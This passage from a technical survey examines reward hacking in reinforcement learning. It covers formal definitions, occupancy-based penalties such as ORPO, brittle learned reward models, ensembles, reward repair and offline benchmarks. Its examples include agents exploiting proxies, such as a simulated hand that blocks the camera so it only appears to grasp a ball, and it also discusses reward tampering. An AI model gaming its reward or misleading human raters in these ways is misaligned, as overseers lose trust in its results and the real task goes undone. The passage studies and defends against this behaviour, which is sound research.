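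The sorting arm shows how much the definitions can differ. With the random starting policy as the reference, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.70. Fully optimising the proxy raises the true return from 5 to 10, so the final policy does not count as hacking, even though the pair of rewards is hackable and the true return has fallen from a peak of 11.25. If the policy at that peak is the reference, the correlation is 0.82 and the same final policy counts as hacking.

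### A boat, a hand and a wrong object

The circling boat scores more points than a racing boat but makes less progress around the course, so if progress is the true reward, the two rewards are hackable. Under the correlation definition, whether circling counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. A competent driver picks up power-ups while advancing along the track, so the points probably correlate with progress, and the circling boat does worse than this driver. An untrained agent that steers at random may never finish a lap either, so the circling boat might do no worse than that reference.

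In a second OpenAI case, from 2017, people judged video of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. The informal definition covers this. So does the definition of Skalse and colleagues, provided that some policy really grasps the ball but looks less convincing. But suppose that the true reward is 1 for a grasp and 0 otherwise, and that training started from a reference policy that never grasped anything. The trained hand also scores 0, which isn't below the reference, so the correlation definition doesn't count this well-known example as hacking. It could do so only if the reference policy sometimes grasped the ball.

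The robot policy in *CriticHack* is harder to judge, because it succeeds more often but also handles the wrong object more often. If the true reward counts only successes, the policy has improved. If the true reward also penalises wrong-object errors, the answer depends on the size of the penalty. For example, if successes rise by 10 percentage points and errors by 5, the true return falls only if the penalty for an error is more than twice the reward for a success. No formal definition can settle the case until someone chooses the penalty. The informal definition doesn't require that choice because it depends only on the errors.

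### Failures that resemble reward hacking

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent does well in training but pursues a different aim in new surroundings, even though the reward may have been correct. Suppose a robot arm learns to pull open a drawer, but trains only in rooms where the drawer is the red object. In a new room, it pulls a red cupboard door instead. This behaviour would score low on the training reward, whereas reward hacking scores high. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests viewing goal misgeneralisation as exploitation of a faulty model of the surroundings in which the agent will later work.

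*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers distinguish it from reward gaming, which means getting a high score without tampering, but the boundary is blurred because a reward that depends on the full state could in principle penalise tampering too. The simulated hand is near this boundary because it controlled what the camera could see without interfering with the camera itself.

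An agent can also exploit an error in a simulator or in a learned *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will do. In this case the reward is correct, but the predicted consequences are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two such models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. As with rewards, it proves that any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable over the set of all stochastic policies. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less than it does for rewards, because some tasks with only three policies have no useful unexploitable pair of models.

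The damage from a small error grows with the planning horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' predictions for any one step differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two models. If one policy then scores higher than another by more than about $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ under one model, it can't score lower by more than that under the other. This bound is $100\delta$ for a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

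### A penalty on where the policy goes

The correlation definition leads to a remedy. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference $D = Z_1 - \rho Z_0$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, $D$ has mean 0 and variance $1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$.

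A new policy visits different states, so the average of $D$ can rise, and this is how hacking happens: the proxy improves through the part unrelated to the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to the standard deviation of $D$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the two occupancy measures differ:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

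Rearranging gives a floor under the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J_{R_0}(\pi) - J_{R_0}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_0} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi) - J_{R_1}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_1} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Nobody can observe the left-hand side, but training can raise the right-hand side. After multiplying through and dropping constants, the policy should maximise

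$$J_{R_1}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_1\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The weight is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ times the proxy's standard deviation for a correlation of 0.5, and $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$ times for a correlation of 0.9. A policy that uses only half of the reference policy's behaviour, and shows that half twice as often, has a chi-squared divergence of 1. For this policy, the theorem guarantees no loss of true reward only if the average proxy reward rises by at least 0.87 standard deviations at the lower correlation, or 0.44 at the higher one. The largest gain that the theorem can guarantee at this divergence also increases with the correlation, from 0.27 to 0.63 standard deviations of the true reward.

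For the sorting arm, with the random start as reference, $\lambda$ is 0.59. The best policy for the penalised objective always lifts metal fast and lifts glass fast with probability 0.875. Its true return is 10.6, compared with 10 for the unpenalised policy and 5 for the reference. The theorem guarantees a gain only over the reference policy, of at least 4.3 in this case, and the actual gain is 5.6. The true return is still below its earlier peak of 11.25, so the penalty has reduced overoptimisation without removing it.

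The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain can't rise above zero. One alternative is to change the proxy instead of constraining the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and proves, under the conditions of its theorem, that optimising its repaired reward can't push the true return below that of the reference policy.

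### Why constraining action probabilities is weaker

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities state by state, but small differences in each state can add up to a large difference in where the agent ends up. Suppose an arm nudges a tray left or right with equal probability, and the new policy nudges it right with probability 0.6. The KL divergence in each state is only 0.02. But after 100 nudges, the chance that the tray has moved at least 20 places to the right rises from about 3% to 54%, which matters if the table ends there. In the simulated diabetes task, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, yet takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

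The paper proves that the problem extends beyond KL divergence. For a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities, and for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. The two kinds of penalty coincide only when each attempt consists of a single action, as when a chatbot gives one answer and the whole answer is treated as the action.

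The chi-squared penalty is also much harsher than the KL penalty on behaviour that was rare under the reference policy, where the proxy is least reliable. If the policy visits a state and action 100 times as often as the reference policy did, each visit adds 99 to the chi-squared average but only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the KL average.

Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because no formula gives them directly for a neural-network policy. In Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit frequencies, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward at each step.

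### True reward in five environments

The experiments used the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators of Pan and colleagues, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the chatbot, the true reward came from a large reward model and the proxy from a small one. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best variant and weight of each type of penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

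| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |

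Without a penalty, every policy ended below its reference, so all five cases count as hacking. Penalties on actions prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic task and none in the diabetes task. Penalties on occupancy improved on the reference everywhere they applied, though in the epidemic task they recovered only about a fifth of the gain available from the true reward. Results also depended on the variant, and in traffic a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, much worse than both penalties on actions.

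These figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best weight, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues replaced the floor with an exact worst case over the set of all rewards that have correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy. If $G$ is the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations, the objective becomes

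$$\rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

Relative to the proxy gain, the penalty now has a weight of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$, which is 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.48 for 0.9. The term $-G^2$ exempts the part of the divergence that was needed to achieve the proxy gain. In the sorting example, the older bound guarantees a gain of 4.1 for the fully optimised arm. The new formula gives 5.0, which equals the actual gain because the true reward happens to be the worst one allowed. An arm that maximised the new objective would lift glass fast with probability 0.82, for a true return of 10.9.

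A second version assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic. The worst-case weights then show which features the policy could be exploiting. Liu and colleagues also trained the discriminator more thoroughly. When they gave ORPO the same training, its policies spent less time in states and actions that the reference policy never visited, so some of the added robustness comes from better estimates of occupancy.

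Results on the true reward were mixed. The new method's main version did better than ORPO in the epidemic task (−11.01 against −12.84) and slightly better in the diabetes task, but worse in the traffic (−750 against −666), tomato (8.24 against 9.10) and chatbot (16.32 against 16.51) tasks. The comparison favours ORPO a little, because its setting was again the one with the best true reward, while the new method's was the one with the best worst-case return.

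By construction, the reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set. In the four control environments, every worst-case return listed for the new method is negative, at every correlation tried. The new method's policies were more robust than ORPO's in most comparisons, but none was guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy would have scored higher on the training objective, so the optimisation, or the estimates it relied on, fell well short of the theory.

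### Can anyone know the correlation?

Both methods need a value for $\rho$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither has a principled way to choose it. They selected values from 0.3 in the traffic task to 0.9 in the diabetes task. A low value is meant to be cautious, but it could do harm. With $\rho$ set to 0.1, the diabetes policy's true reward was −169 thousand, about twice as bad as the reference policy's −80 thousand. At 0.8 it was −33 thousand. They suggest starting with a moderate value, a rule of thumb based on a handful of simulators.

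The correlation can be estimated if someone supplies the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's steps. With 100 independent steps and a measured correlation of 0.7, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79, which corresponds to penalty weights from 0.81 down to 0.62 standard deviations of the proxy. That would be precise enough to be useful, but neighbouring steps in a trajectory resemble one another, so a real sample would have to be larger. A new reference policy would also require a new estimate.

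Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a reward model that generalises well across the reference policy's behaviour should correlate with the true reward there. Checking this directly requires the true reward of individual steps, which can come from a simulator with a hidden reward function or a measured quantity such as commute time. When a reward is learned from human comparisons, the data don't include these values, because raters only say which of two clips they prefer.

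## Why a reward model that predicts ratings well can still train a bad policy

A designer who has only comparisons can still test a reward model by setting some comparisons aside and fitting the model to the rest. The model's *held-out accuracy* is the share of the set-aside comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the clip the rater preferred. Random guessing gives 50%, and reward models for simulated robots often exceed 90%.

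### What held-out accuracy can certify

The argument for trusting an accurate reward model runs as follows:

1. The model predicts nearly all of the held-out comparisons correctly.
2. The fitting never used these comparisons, so the model has learned what the rater looks for and has not just memorised answers.
3. A model that has learned what the rater looks for will also score new behaviour correctly, including whatever behaviour the policy develops in training.
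4. A policy that maximises the model's score will therefore do what the rater wants.

A reward model that ranks held-out comparisons correctly can still score new behaviour wrongly. Held-out clips usually come from the same policies as the clips used for fitting, so the model can rank them correctly using any feature that happens to accompany good behaviour in those clips. Training then changes the policy, and the feature may no longer accompany good behaviour.

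Even if the held-out clips covered every possible behaviour, accuracy would be a weak guarantee of a good policy, because accuracy is an average over pairs, while training looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Suppose a robot has 1,000 behaviours, and the reward model ranks 999 of them correctly but puts one useless behaviour at the top. Only 0.2% of all pairs include the useless behaviour, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. A policy that maximises the score will still choose the useless behaviour every time.

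Two early experiments showed the effect of new behaviour by keeping the reward model fixed. In the Pong test by Christiano and colleagues, the agent learned to volley endlessly. In the Atari test by Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward models misled new agents. The Pong runs with a fixed reward model used about 5,500 oracle labels, the same number as the runs that collected labels throughout training, so the amount of labelling doesn't explain the failure.

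### High accuracy and low success

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured both the reward model's accuracy and the policy's true performance on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on the patient's arm.

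For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. An oracle compared every pair, giving 52,326 comparisons. The held-out test used 1,770 comparisons of 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last two columns show each policy's return under the learned reward.

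| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned return of first policy | Learned return of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward rated the failing policy above the successful one in all three tasks, so the fault lay in the reward. If the training algorithm had simply failed to find a good policy, the learned reward would have rated the successful policy higher. This happened in a fourth task, HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged runner. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward also did badly, but the learned reward gave it 191 and gave the policy trained on the true reward 816,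 so the failure was mostly due to the training algorithm.

The Feeding failure has a simple cause. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. A reward that depends on the distance between spoon and mouth is correct, but a reward that depends on the signed difference, which turns negative behind the mouth, ranks these trajectories in the same way. A simplified version with one coordinate shows the problem:

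| Final position of the spoon | Signed difference $d$ | Correct reward, $-\lvert d \rvert$ | Learned reward, $-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | −30 | 30 |

The two rewards agree exactly on the first three rows, which represent the recorded behaviour, so no comparison of such trajectories could distinguish them. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

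In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. That weight became decisive because the spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in the data.

The 52,326 comparisons are also less varied than their number suggests, since they all involve the same 324 trajectories, derived from one expert. More trajectories raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons (40 trajectories) to 43.7% with 7,140 (120 trajectories) and 60.3% with the full set. In Itch Scratching, success rose only from 0 to 1.3%. Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results show how large the gap between accuracy and performance can be, but not how common it is.

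### Distractors, capacity, noise and missing information

Joint speed is an example of a *distractor*, an input that has no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from Reacher, the policies improved greatly, and performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the reward model had learned the wrong formula for an input that the true reward does use, the difference between spoon and mouth.

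Success rose steadily with reward model size only in the Feeding task with the largest data set. To locate the errors, the experimenters used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of steps and is zero when the functions are equivalent. The larger of two networks was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the steps used to fit the reward (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the steps that the policies visited during training (0.707 against 0.598). A designer who tested both networks on held-out comparisons would probably have picked the larger one.

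Noise in the labels had a similar effect. When the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always choosing the better trajectory, fewer than 3% of the labels changed. Held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. In Feeding, the reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels on the old steps (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the new steps (0.164 against 0.130). Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy trained worse policies than models with less data and 98.5% accuracy.

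The largest single effect came in a version of Feeding where the reward model received no information about the food, such as how much had reached the mouth or fallen on the floor. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot failed because the reward model couldn't distinguish feeding from spilling without information about the food.

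In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though it had all the information it needed, perfect labels, no distractors and larger networks. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. Performance improved greatly when the experimenters added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. The network had apparently learned simpler quantities that correlated with scratching in the data.

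### A reward that trained one agent and fails the next

In these experiments the reward model was finished before the policy began to learn. Collecting labels throughout training keeps the comparisons up to date. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) expanded the frozen-reward check from the Atari study to test whether good performance by a policy trained this way shows that the learned reward is sound. They first trained an agent, the *sampler*, alongside a reward model that kept receiving labels on the sampler's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a *relearner*, a new agent that started from random behaviour.

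On HalfCheetah, every reward model received 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments in 50 rounds. The experimenters varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model. With more training, the samplers earned higher true returns, but the relearners earned lower ones. A researcher who looked only at the sampler's returns would have chosen the setting with the worst reward model.

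The likely reason is that a well-trained sampler runs well for most of its training, so most of the labelled segments show good running. Segments from an 8-million-step run clustered at high true reward, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range. Few comparisons in the 8-million-step data show how to get from flailing to running. The sampler got past that stage with the help of earlier versions of the reward model, which no longer exist. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and found no similar trend in a small grid world.

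Their result matters when a team wants to reuse the reward for a new robot, a larger network or a better training algorithm. It matters less to someone who wants a single policy for a fixed environment, because they can keep the sampler and discard the reward. The result also means that a successful run shows only that the sequence of reward models guided one agent well, not that the last reward model describes the task.

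### Wrong rewards and inflated values

These four studies, from 2017 to 2023, are dated because they used small networks, mostly oracle labels, and algorithms that have since been improved on. Newer work still builds on their shared diagnosis and adds to it a second source of error, between the reward model and the policy.

Most current control algorithms don't add up the predicted rewards directly. They train a second network to estimate the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, using the target

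$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions that the value network overrates. Their inflated values then enter the targets for earlier steps, which spreads the error. This would happen even with a perfect reward, but a reward model that overrates an outcome makes it worse, because the value estimates carry that error back to every step that leads to the outcome.

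In 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, treated the two errors separately. They point out that the Bradley–Terry loss has no natural stopping point when the labels are consistent. If a rater always prefers one clip, widening the difference between the two predicted sums always lowers the loss, so with few labels the model becomes extremely confident about small details. Their remedy replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The best difference is then finite:

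$$\hat R_1 - \hat R_2 = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To address the inflated values, they train a second, cautious estimate of $Q$ whose lookahead uses only actions the agent has already tried and stored in memory. They then add a KL penalty for policies that depart from the actions this estimate favours.

They removed each remedy in turn on three simulated tasks:

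| Task | Both remedies | No label smoothing | No cautious values | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success, %) | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweep Into (success, %) | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

Removing the cautious values did more damage in all three tasks, so some errors that seem to come from the reward model may come from the value estimates. On Cheetah Run, the value estimates exceeded the true values by 7% with both remedies, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. This measurement doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error, because the estimates were based on learned rewards and the true values on the true reward, so overestimating the reward would also make the value estimates too high.

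### Fresh labels and ensembles

The most direct response to new behaviour is to label it. If the feeding robot starts moving its spoon behind the patient's head, a rater can supply the missing comparison by judging a clip of this against ordinary feeding. In the Atari experiments, continued labelling made the falls in true reward temporary. Tien and colleagues also tried this on their failing tasks. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the newest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model's accuracy stayed very high, but the policies stayed poor. Correcting one error may have left the policy free to exploit another, but the experiment, which Tien and colleagues call preliminary, doesn't settle the cause.

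Fresh labels also have to cover varied behaviour. The HalfCheetah result suggests that when labels stay too close to what a competent agent does, the reward model doesn't learn to score incompetent behaviour, so it guides a new agent poorly.

Another response is to use an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several reward models. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, two rooms shared a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers seldom visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was mostly guesswork. With a single reward network, some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five, every relearner across 20 runs did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with a single network as with the ensemble.

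An idealised calculation shows why averaging can help. Suppose that 200 unvisited squares each receive a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that a square must score above 2 to look better than the inner room. With one network, there is a 99% chance that at least one unvisited square scores above 2. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to below 0.1%.

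The calculation assumes that the networks' errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls only to 0.92 and the chance is still about 95%. In the grid world, each square was a separate input, so the networks were unlikely to make the same mistake. In Feeding, five networks fitted to trajectories from the front would probably all learn the signed difference, and averaging would preserve it. Ensembles therefore help when the networks are guessing, but they do little to correct errors caused by misleading data. All the methods in the STAR comparison used three reward models, including the two methods that overrated values by 25% and 32%.

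A more cautious version, called *pessimism*, lowers the score wherever the ensemble's predictions differ or there is little data. It has the same weakness when every network gives the same wrong answer. STAR's cautious value estimate has a further limit because it only marks down actions that are missing from the agent's memory. Once the agent has tried an exploit, the memory contains it with its high learned reward, and only a new label can correct that reward.

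A policy can also learn to exploit a penalty meant to keep it close to familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to recognise the steps used for reward learning, froze it, and penalised the policy for steps that looked unfamiliar. The penalty did not improve the result at any weight they tried, and the policies learned to exploit the discriminator as well. Occupancy regularisation in ORPO avoids the problem of a frozen discriminator by retraining it as the policy changes.

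### REBEL: letting the policy influence the reward

Engineers who train language models can anchor the new policy to a competent starting policy, but robots often have none. Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, therefore put the constraint on the reward. Their reward model maximises

$$\log P(\text{labels} \mid \hat r) + \lambda\, V_{\hat r}(\pi_k)$$

where the first term measures how well the reward explains the comparisons and the second is the return that it assigns to the current policy $\pi_k$. Among rewards that explain the comparisons equally well, this favours one under which the current policy already does well. The stated purpose is to keep the new reward close to the one that produced the policy. On a simulated walking robot, the method needed up to 70% less experience than PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm from 2021, and a variant of PEBBLE to reach a similar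 return.

In a later version of *REBEL*, Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) derive the term from the fact that the reward shapes the policy, which in turn determines which behaviour gets labelled. The derivation reverses the term's sign, so the fitting subtracts the policy's return, but the explanation in words still describes a reward that gives the current policy a high return.

The sign matters once the policy has begun to exploit an error: adding the policy's return helps preserve the error, while subtracting it lowers the exploit's reward unless the comparisons support that reward. With either sign, the term also changes when a constant is added to every step's reward. Such a constant doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the network's outputs need a fixed range or scale. The later version reports the best true returns on walker and cheetah tasks, averaged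 over three runs with simulated raters. These curves are evidence of faster learning, but they don't establish that the regulariser works by reducing overoptimisation, because they show only the true return and not the predicted one.

### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts with a designer's hand-written proxy reward $R_1$ and learns a correction $g$ for each step, giving a repaired reward of $R_1 + g$. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward, and a rater compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. The labels therefore cover whatever the policy has just learned to exploit, and each comparison contrasts that with a different kind of behaviour.

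The fitting minimises the usual preference loss plus two charges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(R_1+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. The first penalty discourages any change if the original proxy already ranks a pair as the rater does. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the second penalty discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other trajectory.

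Suppose the proxy gives the tomato-watering robot 10 for a trajectory spent in the sprinkler and 3 for a reference trajectory that waters three tomatoes, and the rater prefers the reference. The ordinary loss would lower the sprinkler trajectory's total and raise the reference's total by equal amounts. The policy would then learn to copy the reference and ignore the remaining tomatoes, which is what happened when the experimenters removed the two penalties. With the penalties, the policy no longer favours the sprinkler, and the other tomatoes keep the reward the designer gave them.

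The experiments used the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and tomato simulators, with oracle labels, three runs per method, and between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round. Within these budgets, reward repair matched or beat every alternative on the true reward in all four simulators. One alternative was an ensemble of five reward models learned from scratch with fresh labels. Its performance went up and down as comparisons accumulated, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to reward repair, which suggests the reference is useful mainly as a contrast.

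The paper also reports the check that McKinney and colleagues had called for. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks. When training ran for more steps than were used during repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks. It eventually got worse in the diabetes task, so the repaired reward there was still open to overoptimisation.

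The guarantee that the final policy does at least as well as the reference assumes unlimited data and error-free labels based on regret, whereas the experiments used noisy labels drawn from sums of rewards. A policy that meets the guarantee may still not be the best one. In the paper's small example, the repaired policy beats the reference, but learning stops while a better option exists because every new comparison confirms the current ranking.

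### Benchmarks on which the reward hardly matters

A wrong reward does no harm in some experiments in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts during training. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a trivial reward was enough to train a good policy on many offline tasks. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained good policies on many benchmark data sets using rewards that were zero everywhere, and even using the true rewards with their signs reversed.

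Their explanation involves both the algorithm and the data. An offline agent can't test actions that are missing from the recordings, so offline algorithms pessimistically treat those actions as bad. This gives the agent a reason to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible, which is most of the task if the recordings are mostly good. For example, a data set for a hopping robot might contain long recordings of steady hopping and short ones that end in a fall. If the reward is zero everywhere, the agent's only incentive is to stay within the data. Falling leads to states where the recordings stop, so the agent learns to keep hopping.

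This is consistent with the failures in Feeding and Reacher, where the agents were free to try anything and training led them to behaviour that the reward model had never been fitted to. Pessimism keeps the policy away from most of that behaviour, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model's errors there. This protection depends on the recordings, and would be much weaker if they included bad behaviour that lasts as long as the good, or if the task required something that nobody had recorded.

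A high policy score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good. Bai and colleagues reported offline results using real human comparisons. On a data set of medium and expert walking, five methods that learned from comparisons scored between 108.3 and 110.1, and two algorithms given the true reward scored 107.8 and 110.0. These scores can't rank the reward models, but they don't prove that the reward was irrelevant, because all five methods might have learned it well. Training the same algorithm on a constant reward would test this. If it also scores about 108, the benchmark tests the data and the algorithm rather than the reward model.

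The methods' scores do differ on other data sets in the same comparison. On one with recordings of mixed quality from a hopping robot, a plain reward network scored 11.6, while the other four methods scored between 73.6 and 85.3. On a large maze, the five methods scored from 0 to 48. But the two algorithms that received the true reward scored 44.4 and 0 on that maze, so a low score can be due to either the training algorithm or the reward.

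A study that judges reward models by policy score should therefore also report the scores of policies trained on the true reward and on a constant reward, using the same algorithm and data. Only the range between those two scores can reflect the quality of the learned reward. If the constant reward yields a score of 20 and the true reward yields 80, a learned reward that yields 65 has recovered three quarters of the range. If the constant reward yields 78 instead, the benchmark can barely distinguish a good reward model from a useless one.

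## What people are judging when they rate a sequence of actions

Nearly all the reward models described so far rest on the assumption that raters add up the rewards in each clip and prefer the clip with the larger sum. If raters judge something else, the training algorithm will use the fitted numbers as rewards even though they measure something different, and collecting more labels won't fix this. The main alternative is that raters judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

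### Partial return and regret

If $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return of segment $\sigma$ under the true reward, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\big(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)\big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the value function and action-value function of the best possible policy. Regret adds up what each action in the segment cost compared with the best action available:

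$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

A segment made up entirely of best choices has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

If actions have no random effects and later rewards count in full, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is just the reward for the step plus $V^*$ of the next state. The values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

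$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

This is the best return possible at the start, minus what the agent collected and the best it can still get. For two segments, the quantity inside the logistic function becomes

$$\big[R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)\big] + \big[V^*(\text{end}_1) - V^*(\text{end}_2)\big] - \big[V^*(\text{start}_1) - V^*(\text{start}_2)\big]$$

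If both segments start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If both run until the task is over, no further reward is possible, so both end values are zero and so is the middle bracket. When both conditions hold, only the difference in partial returns remains, and the two accounts agree exactly. The dispute is therefore mostly about clips cut from the middle of an attempt, which are what raters in control research usually judge.

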